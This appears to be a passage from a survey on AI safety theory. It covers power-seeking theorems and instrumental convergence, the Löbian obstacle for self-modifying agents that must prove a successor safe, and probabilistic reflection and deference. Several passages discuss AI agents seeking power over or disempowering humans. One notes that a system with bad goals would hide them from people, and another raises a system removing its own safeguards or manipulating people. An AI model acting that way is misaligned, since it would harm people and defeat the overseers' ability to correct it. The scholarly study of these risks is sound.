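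Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. It isn't clear that removing humanity would give Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. He also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

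### Which kinds of power most agents would choose

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He accepts that the existing theorems assume too much about rewards and environments. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility over the final outcomes. Its utility function can be drawn from any distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

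He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Position X can offer a wider range of lotteries than position Y in several senses, which support predictions of different strength.

| X gives more power than Y because | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More than half the time |
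| X's lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction | With probability 1 |
| The first condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| The second condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

Survival usually satisfies the first condition, because an agent that survives can do nothing, which has the same result as being destroyed. Having more money or computing power may come close to satisfying the second, if it raises the agent's chance of success whatever its goal is.

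Gallow had objected that some definitions make power trivially valuable, so that cost-free power is worth having only in the sense that cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for costs, because if X is superior in the second sense, any agent that isn't completely indifferent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach X.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option is more powerful in any of these senses. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could solve this problem. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others.

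| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. An observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't say which position a random agent will probably choose.

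The prediction is much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that chance to a position with little influence, unless it expects to do very well anyway or would lose a lot by trying. If AI agents instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

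Several people can also have power in his sense at the same time. If a group is ordering pizza and everyone will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each member has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly a contest. Even then, an agent may want only some power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, and which may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

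### Goals that come from training

All these results apply to an observer who knows almost nothing about the agent's goal. Developers know more, because they choose what to train a system on. If training makes A the best end state with probability 0.95, the agent goes right with probability 0.05, no matter how many end states are on the right.

Thorstad illustrates this point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would favour robbery, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements of the values would favour a crime. But his chance of becoming a criminal does not rise with the number of crimes available, because he got his values from his upbringing, not by shuffling them. He expects the same to hold for a system that can learn values reasonably well from reasonably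 well-chosen training.

Turner and colleagues had granted part of this in their original paper. They noted that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. Turner was harsher in May 2023, when he added a note to an earlier forum post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in training, rewards adjust the system's internal workings, and the system need not end up with reward as its goal. His work with Tadepalli on retargetable agents avoids some of this problem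 but does not show which goals training will produce.

Experiments show that training can produce goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and kept cutting as fast as it could in new surroundings, until it had destroyed the forest. The first agent seems to have pursued keys as an end in themselves, so its behavior is evidence of a misdirected final goal and not of instrumental convergence, although collecting more keys than it could use looks a little like hoarding resources. Thorstad also objects that these were very simple systems, and that a language model trained on most areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

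He ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, a plan that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined such a machine adopting. The model answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

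Thorstad takes these answers as evidence that a language model can understand a badly specified goal as its user meant it. They are some evidence against the fear that a capable system would take such an instruction literally, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it were acting on its own and more power would help it. Thorstad mentions this difficulty when he discusses how to detect bad goals, noting that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

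## A program that must prove its successor safe

An agent that builds its own successor can write the goal into the successor's code, so it does not have to question the successor about its goals, as Thorstad questioned GPT-4o. But the agent still cannot foresee what a more capable successor will do. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated this as a problem in mathematical logic. Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal, and one possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. They asked whether the agent could ever prove that building the successor would achieve its goal.

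A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the obvious argument for trusting the successor, which is that it acts only on proofs of the same kind the agent itself relies on. All the known workarounds have drawbacks.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a design "tiling" if an agent with that design would not choose to change it in its successors, so the design repeats from one agent to the next like tiles on a floor. Their rule of acting only on proof resembles that of the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

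### What the agent has to prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and a program can check any proof in it. Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for the whole numbers, is a standard example. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger. Here $T$ is the agent's system, and $\Box\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Kurt Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers, so $\Box\varphi$ is itself a statement about numbers, and $T$ can be used to prove things about itself.

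An agent using backward induction, the textbook method for planning several steps ahead, would work out what its successor will do in each situation and check that every one of those actions is good. Vinge's principle rules this out for a more capable successor. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares verifying a military drone with verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general is a different problem, because it is supposed to come up with strategies nobody expected.

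Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let the agent's proof mention the successor's actions only in statements that hold "for every action". The agent may read the successor's code and prove, for example, that the successor never moves its motors until it has found a valid proof, but the agent is not allowed to work out which action that proof will be about.

Write $D(a)$ for "the successor takes action $a$" and $G$ for "the goal is achieved". The agent would like to argue as follows:

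1. For every action $a$, $D(a) \to \Box(D(a) \to G)$. The successor takes an action only if $T$ proves that taking it achieves the goal.
2. For every action $a$, $\Box(D(a) \to G) \to (D(a) \to G)$. If $T$ proves this, it is true.
3. For every action $a$, $D(a) \to G$. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. The successor takes some action.
5. Therefore $G$.

The agent can get line 1 from the successor's code. It can also get line 4 from the code, or else prove separately that a successor that does nothing causes no harm. Line 2 is the one the agent can't prove, even though it seems the least questionable, since it is only a statement of confidence in the agent's own system.

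### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and to any stronger system of the usual kind:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

So $T$ proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that was still open at the time. If $T$ proved merely that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, $T$ would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. The paper also proves a version of the theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

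The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$, because two proofs can be joined into one.
- $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$, which is the first fact carried out inside $T$.

It also needs a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. A standard construction of Gödel's provides one for which $T$ proves that $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \to \varphi$. In words, $L$ is the sentence "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Then $T$ proves each of these lines:

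1. $L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)$, by the construction of $L$.
2. $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to \varphi)$, from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$, from line 2 and the second fact.
4. $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$, from line 3, because $\Box L$ gives $\Box\Box L$ by the third fact.
5. $\Box L \to \varphi$, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. $L$, because line 5 is equivalent to $L$.
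7. $\Box L$, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. $\varphi$, from lines 5 and 7.

If $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that $T$ never proves a contradiction. The theorem then implies that a consistent $T$ cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves line 2 of the argument about the successor only for actions where it already proves $D(a) \to G$. If action $a$ would be disastrous, the agent has to prove without line 2 that the successor will never take it. It might do this by running the successor's entire search for proofs, but that would be simulating the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

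If we try to fix the rule by loosening it, so that an action counts as approved if it is safe or if $T$ proves that it is approved, the new rule approves every action, even if nobody has shown that the action is safe. By definition, an action that is provably approved is approved, so $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the statement "this action is approved". By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves $\varphi$, so the action is approved.

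*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the obstacle for a machine that has no plans to replace itself. The machine is allowed to act once it has proved a sentence $A$, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same system. When the assistant reports success, the machine can conclude that $A$ is provable, but not that $A$ is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict that the check will succeed. If the machine finds a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, but the proof of $A$ itself is astronomically long, it can never act.

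### An agent with a safe fallback

The obstacle arises even if the successor only has to do no worse than some default, which is all that Fallenstein and Soares (2014) ask in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world but won't solve its problems. To find something better, the agent relies on a clever component called the suggester, which it does not fully trust. The suggester can propose another action, together with a proof that that action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes what $T$ proves can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback would.

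Now let the suggester propose building a successor with the same design. To accept, the agent needs a proof that covers three points:

- The expected utility of building the successor is an average over what the successor may observe next, counting in each case the action it would then take. (A separate term covers the chance that the machine breaks or somebody tampers with it.)
- If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the agent's present fallback.
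- Whatever the successor observes, the action it takes is at least as good as its fallback.

Fallenstein and Soares take the first two points as assumptions about the environment. The agent can't establish from the code that the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback. The code ensures that the successor either takes the fallback or has a proof in $T$ that its action is at least as good, but the agent would also have to assume that what $T$ proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. If the agent could assume this for every action, it could also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make doing nothing the worst possible policy.

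### A button that every agent leaves to the next

Fallenstein and Soares use an example called the procrastination paradox to argue that the obstacle is more than a quirk of formal logic and that even a sensible agent shouldn't simply be allowed to trust its own system. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. Pressing is the fallback action and is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the next agent's choice is worth.

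The agent reasons that the next agent will either press the button or wait. If it presses, the goal is met. If it waits, it must have proved that waiting is worth at least 1, and since its proofs are trustworthy, a later agent will press the button. Waiting is therefore at least as good as pressing, so the agent waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

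An agent that reasons in ZFC without assuming that ZFC's theorems are true can't complete this argument. It finds no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questioned whether there was a problem to solve. The commenter rightly described the argument as a recursion without a base case, in which each agent passes the job on and nobody has shown that the passing stops. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a rule that ends the chain, somebody will press the button. A small penalty for delay would also be enough, because the argument would then show only that the button gets pressed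 later, which is worse than pressing it now. But people looking for a way around Löb's theorem usually want an endless chain of trust, and an agent in such a chain must distinguish a job that somebody will do from one that everybody will pass on.

### Chains of systems

The simplest way around the theorem is for each agent to trust a weaker system than its own. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ together with the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the chain reaches ZFC and stops. Starting higher doesn't remove the limit, because even if the sequence is extended beyond all the finite numbers, any descending path ends after finitely many steps.

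The successors also become worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts the heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The monster eventually dies whatever the player does. Peano arithmetic proves this for each height of monster separately, but it does not prove the general statement for all heights. The general statement follows if we add the axiom that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. An agent that hands over to a successor without that axiom gives up knowledge of this kind.

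An ascending chain, in which $T_0$ includes trust in $T_1$, $T_1$ includes trust in $T_2$, and so on forever, fails in its plain form. Adding 1 to every index turns any proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$, and $T_0$ can prove this. Because $T_0$ includes trust in $T_1$, it can then prove that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

In Herreshoff's repair, known as the waterfall, all the systems extend Peano arithmetic, and $T_n$ includes trust in $T_{n+1}$ only on the condition that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, the condition always holds, and an agent can check it for any particular $n$ by a finite calculation. But nobody can prove in Peano arithmetic that it holds for every $n$, since that would prove ZFC consistent. The trick of adding 1 to every index therefore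 no longer works. Each agent can approve the next indefinitely, and every agent's system is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic.

These systems prove something false. If the condition held for every $n$, the trick would make $T_0$ inconsistent, so $T_0$ proves that the condition fails for some $n$, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. Each agent in the chain therefore has a proof that the waterfall ends at some level, although it continues past every level one can name. In the button problem, the agents all wait and nobody presses the button. Their proofs that somebody will press it are compatible with the false theorem that there is a last agent, who would have no successor to trust.

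Fallenstein and Soares report a better result, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each system includes the assumption that any statement the next one proves is true, provided that a program could check the statement case by case. An example is "for every time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$". "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not have this form, since no finite amount of waiting could refute it. Because the systems prove only true statements, no agent can use them to prove that somebody will press a button that nobody presses.

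Comparisons of expected utility can also have the required form if later rewards count for less and less. Plan A is then at least as good as plan B exactly when, for every pair of times $t$ and $t'$, what A earns by time $t$ plus the most it could earn afterwards is at least what B earns by time $t'$. Each pair can be checked with a finite calculation. With this change, an agent can justify an endless series of rewrites if a computer could in principle calculate the rewards in its environment, though the agent still has to move to a new system each time.

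### Safety for an unknown number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism (later called model polymorphism), lets the agent and its successor use the same system. The system contains a symbol $k$ that stands for an unspecified whole number. It replaces the forbidden step from "provable" to "true" with a weaker axiom: if $k$ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about $k$, then the statement is true with $k-1$ in place of $k$.

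Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for $k$ steps, and its successor follows the same rule one step later. The agent knows that the successor will have a proof of safety for $k$ steps from when it starts. The axiom lets the agent conclude only that the successor's action is safe for $k-1$ steps. Since the successor starts one step later, those $k-1$ steps end $k$ steps from now, which is as far ahead as the agent has to prove safety.

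The axiom is consistent whatever number $k$ stands for. If $k$ is 0, the axiom never applies. If all the theorems are true when $k$ is $n$, they are also true when $k$ is $n+1$, because the axiom then requires only that they hold for $n$. Someone outside the system can therefore see that the agents are safe for a billion steps, or for any other number. The agents themselves can prove safety only for "$k$ steps", and it isn't clear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number. They do still press the button, because the system is true of the ordinary whole numbers and so can't prove that somebody will press a button that everybody leaves alone.

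*New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where much of this work took place, describes a 2015 attempt by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar to implement the idea in HOL, a family of programs for writing and checking formal proofs. They showed that certain statements are true if HOL's model of itself proves them. They also ran into difficulties that had not been apparent in the theory, mostly involving a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

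### Acting on what is provable

Weaver changes the rule for acting instead of the system's trust in its proofs. His machine with the assistant would have no trouble if its programmers let it act on "$A$ is provable" as well as on $A$. It could then rely on the assistant's report, or on a short proof that a long proof of $A$ exists.

Two other cases are harder. The machine may prove "$A$ is true or $A$ is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it may need to know that something holds for every number, when it has proved only that each case is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always infer that a statement holds for every number from a proof that each case is provable. Weaver shows that no consistent system containing Peano arithmetic can. For any number $g$, consider the claim that $g$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$. If the claim is true,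 a finite calculation proves it. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. So the system proves that every case is provable. If it could then prove that no number encodes a proof of $0=1$, it would have proved its own consistency.

In Weaver's solution, a sentence is called assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow a system to infer "$A$ is assertible" from $A$, but not $A$ from "$A$ is assertible", and they do not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, a system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without becoming inconsistent, provided that the arithmetic it starts from is sound. The machine may then act on "$A$ is assertible" wherever it could act on $A$, which settles all four cases.

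Assertibility does not by itself let the machine hand over to a successor that acts on its own. The machine would have to approve every judgement the successor might make, and each handover adds a layer of assertibility. If the successor shows that success is assertible, the machine can show only that it is assertible that success is assertible. Weaver mentions the option of letting the successor prove theorems but never act. For successors that do act, he gives each agent an unspecified number of layers that it will accept, one fewer than its predecessor's. Ordinary counting numbers cannot go down by one forever, but assuming a sequence that does leads to no contradiction, because any finite part of it is possible. Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, admits that his own is also nonstandard, and doubts that the problem as they posed it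 has a standard solution. The sequence of true systems that Fallenstein and Soares report is some evidence that it does, although their approach limits what the agents trust each other about.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that the obstacle disappears if one describes agents differently. On its description, any agent that relies on a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that the logic's proofs are sound, and this belief covers other agents' proofs too. That seems true of someone who merely uses logic as a tool. But an agent that wants to approve a successor with the same outside belief must also trust the conclusions the successor draws from that belief. The logic and the belief together form a stronger system, and the agent faces the descending chain again.

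*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs logics of knowledge and belief that lack some condition Löb's theorem needs. One reason it gives is that a realistic agent should be modest about its own beliefs. These logics may describe people better, but they don't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, where all three facts behind the theorem hold.

### Copies, notebooks and self-destruction

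By the summer of 2015, some designs avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Nobody was satisfied with them, but it was hard to say what was missing. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post written at the end of a MIRI workshop that summer, lists three further tests.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that needs a lot of computation and sees a copy of itself choose action $a$ in the same situation. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it should be able to take $a$ too without repeating the computation. None of the designs so far allows this. A waterfall agent trusts its successors but not its equals. An agent with model polymorphism trusts a copy about later decisions but not about the current one.

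A commenter thought the agent was right to refuse. Suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action $a$. The agent could reason that it takes only safe actions, so $a$ must be safe, and then take it, even though $a$ could be anything. The commenter wanted a guarantee that for every decision, some version of the agent has actually done the reasoning. The post's author then added the condition that the copy must have decided for itself, or at least that a chain of imitators must begin with one that did. This condition supplies the base case that was missing from the story of the button.

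In the notebook problem, an agent proves a theorem, runs short of memory, and records the theorem in a notebook. When it needs the theorem a week later, it can conclude from the entry that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so the note is useless. Weaver's idea of treating "provable" as good enough for action handles this case. According to the post, it does not handle imitation, because the agent knows that its copy had a proof with some number of layers of provability, but not how many.

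The last test is whether an agent with a strict safety requirement can keep running without modifying itself. Such an agent cannot prove that it will be safe in the future, so it may prefer to destroy itself. A waterfall agent avoids this only by replacing itself with a slightly different version every time it examines its own code, which its builders would not want. Model polymorphism lets an agent continue without replacing itself. Yudkowsky objected that it passes only on a technicality, because the agent trusts its later self just for being later, so the passage of time substitutes for the modification the agent would otherwise have to make.

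| Design | Successors it can approve | What happens to the button | Can it approve staying exactly as it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending chain | A fixed number, such as seven | Pressed by the end of the chain | No |
| Waterfall | Any number | Never pressed | No |
| Consistency waterfall, a modified version | Any number | Pressed | No |
| Model polymorphism | Any number | Pressed | Yes |

### Whether a real agent would need proofs

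An obvious objection is that programs that rewrite themselves already exist, and they rely on tests instead of proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own code to get better at programming tasks. Despite its name, it does not need Schmidhuber's proofs. Its changes to itself included better editing tools, a step for validating patches and a record of earlier changes that had failed.

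In the abstract of a 2015 report, which appears in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares admit that their assumption is unrealistic because real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Part of their defence is that logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and a successor is made of source code. They also point out that people already use formal methods when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent about to replace itself with something more capable might want at least as much assurance, even if it decided everything else by weighing probabilities.

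A program's test score is weak evidence about the later versions that an argument about successors has to cover. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a self-modifying agent's score on coding benchmarks does not closely match its potential for further improvement. They note that recent agents of this kind favour higher-scoring versions on the assumption that these are also the best starting points for further changes. This finding doesn't show that proofs would do better in practice. A proof needs an exact statement of what it is supposed to establish, and Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods for AI, called proofs about AI premature because the specifications were still unclear. But he thought that AI systems might use proofs for some tasks, and that formal methods could already clarify how a system should reason about a more powerful one.

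One could also avoid the problem by never letting the agent replace its most basic part. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, would prefer to assume a fixed learning algorithm, within which the AI can become very powerful. The commenter suspects that this would make it easier to argue that the AI ends up with desirable properties, and doubts that tackling the Löbian obstacle is worth the extra difficulty unless the aim is a system that improves itself to superintelligence. This seems reasonable as long as the fixed part stays fixed. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski worries that a capable system might have reason to remove its safeguards, by changing its own code or by manipulating people, and studies tiling for agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

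Fallenstein and Soares also expect similar problems to arise without proofs. The only thing the button argument takes from logic is each agent's confidence in the next one's reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that replaces proofs with probabilities, and the procrastination paradox arises there in almost the same form. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives a more hopeful account of a different kind of reasoner, one that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. If such a reasoner trusts itself and finds an argument that a good argument for some conclusion exists, it should change its estimate immediately, without looking for the good argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, but nobody yet knows how to build such a reasoner in enough detail to check.

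## A reasoner that trusts its own later beliefs

An agent that works with probabilities does not have to prove that its successor's conclusions are true. It only has to expect them to be better than its own. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for the simplest case, in which the successor is the same person a day later. Write $P_0(A)$ for her probability for a claim $A$ today and $P_1(A)$ for her probability tomorrow. Van Fraassen's principle, which he called Reflection, is

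$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)=r.$$

On the supposition that she will be 80% sure tomorrow, she should be 80% sure today. If she can't tell what she will think tomorrow, she can average over the possibilities, which gives

$$P_0(A)=\mathbb{E}_0[P_1(A)].$$

The probability a reasoner assigns to a claim today should equal the expected value of the probability it will assign tomorrow, because a reasoner that expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident now.

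In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) credits Haim Gaifman with extending the rule to other people. In Gaifman's sense, someone is an expert for Ann if she would adopt that person's probability on learning it. Adopting it is called deference.

### Letting a better-informed adviser choose

Suppose Ann, the club player, gives probability 0.5 to the claim that White can force a win from a certain position. A stronger player will study the position overnight and arrive at a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and Ann thinks the two are equally likely. In the morning somebody will offer Ann a bet that pays 1 if White can force a win and costs 1 if not. She may decline it.

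If Ann decides for herself, the bet is worth $0.5-0.5=0$, so she may as well decline. If the adviser decides, he will accept at 0.8 and decline at 0.2. The arrangement is then worth

$$\tfrac12(0.8-0.2)+\tfrac12(0)=0.3.$$

Ann gives each choice a probability of one half, so she has no idea whether the adviser will accept, but she still expects to gain 0.3. As with the sacrifice in chess, the gain comes from the connection between what the adviser chooses and how good the choice is.

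The same reasoning works for any number of options. Suppose Ann would adopt the adviser's probabilities on learning them. Then, whatever opinion he reaches, she would agree with him about the expected value of every option. He picks the option with the highest expected value, so she would judge his choice at least as good as any option she could have fixed in advance. This is true for each opinion he might reach, so it is also true on average.

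The argument works only if Ann considers the adviser well calibrated. Let $c$ be her probability for $A$ once she learns that his is 0.8. Letting him decide is then worth $\tfrac12(2c-1)$, or $c-\tfrac12$.

| Ann's probability for $A$, given that the adviser arrives at 0.8 | Value of letting him decide |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 |

In every row, the adviser's possible probabilities average 0.5, the same as Ann's own probability. She therefore can't use the averaged form of Reflection to decide whether to delegate, and needs the conditional form. The second row also shows that an overconfident adviser can still be worth using for this bet. He would be a bad choice for a bet that wins 1 or loses 3. He would accept it at 0.8, but Ann's probability given his 0.8 is only 0.7, which makes the expected value −0.2.

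The adviser must also share Ann's goal. If he earns a commission on every accepted bet, he accepts at both 0.8 and 0.2, and her expected gain is zero. If he wins whatever Ann loses, he accepts only at 0.2, and she expects to lose 0.3. Better information makes such an adviser worse for her. If he arrived at 0.99 or 0.01 instead, she would expect to lose 0.49. With an AI adviser, a shared goal may be the harder condition to check, because training can produce goals that nobody intended.

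### Future selves that do not deserve trust

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out in detail. Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance that she will be 80% sure of $A$ tomorrow, but thinks that $A$ would be only 60% likely in that case. A bookmaker can then offer her three bets, each of which she considers fair at the time:

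- Today she sells a ticket for 0.6 that pays the holder 1 if $A$ is true. The sale is off unless she reaches 80% tomorrow.
- Today she bets 0.1 at even odds that she will reach 80%.
- Tomorrow, if she has reached 80%, she buys a ticket for 0.8 that pays her 1 if $A$ is true.

| What happens | Ticket sold | Even bet | Ticket bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reaches 80% and $A$ is true | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
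| She reaches 80% and $A$ is false | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| She does not reach 80% | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

She loses 0.1 whatever happens. Philosophers have found many cases where following Reflection would be absurd, even though the sure loss looks like a strong argument for it. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not be 99% sure today. William Talbott describes a person eating spaghetti who will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She shouldn't now be only 10% confident that she is eating spaghetti.

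In a thought experiment by Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss sends a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains. Had it sent her by sea, the monks escorting her would have replaced her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. So although she can see the mountains now, she will be only 50% sure when she arrives that she came through them.

Briggs argues that Reflection is correct for a person who is certain of two things. She must be certain that whatever she learns will be true, and that she will respond to it by conditionalizing, which means adopting the probabilities she now has on the supposition of what she learns. Few people are certain of either, so Briggs adds a correction:

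$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=r)=r-D_r.$$

Here $D_r$ is how far she expects $r$ to exceed the support her later evidence will actually give $A$. In Patrick Maher's example, Persi is a magician who is 90% likely to know how a coin landed and is so persuasive that his listeners always believe him completely. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, or 0.95. A listener who expects to be certain of heads tomorrow should therefore subtract 0.05 from 1. For LSQ, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect, so her probability that she can fly does not change.

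Briggs derives the corrected principle from the laws of probability alone, so it has no exceptions, but it doesn't specify how large $D_r$ is. In a case adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Briggs accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that if the scientist expects her later evidence to be sound, she should lower her confidence now.

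On this account, the sure loss in the Dutch book shows that the person doubts her later judgement, not that her beliefs are incoherent. The bookmaker profits by trading with her again later, when she will act on that judgement. A person who expects to take LSQ, a drug that will convince her she can fly, could avoid the loss by believing today that she can fly, but that belief would be false.

Spohn lets the person judge whether a change in her beliefs will be for the better. If it will be for the worse, he reverses the principle, and the later self should adopt the earlier self's probabilities. So the next day, the forgetful diner should trust what she thought at dinner, if she can find out what that was.

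### Advisers who doubt themselves

Reflection has a problem even with a good expert, if the expert is unsure of being the best one available. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert modest. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that his own probabilities are the expert ones. If Ann supposes that they are, Reflection requires her to adopt all of them, including the 70%. But on that supposition she must be 100% sure that they are. She therefore can't satisfy Reflection if she thinks the expert might be modest.

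A popular repair is for Ann to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that he is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak, using an example in which Ann considers two possibilities, $a$ and $b$, equally likely. The table compares two experts, whose probabilities depend on which possibility is true. The last column gives the value of letting each expert decide whether to take a bet that wins 1 if $a$ and loses 1 if $b$.

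| | Probability for $a$ if $a$ is true | Probability for $a$ if $b$ is true | Average | Value of letting the expert decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Modest expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

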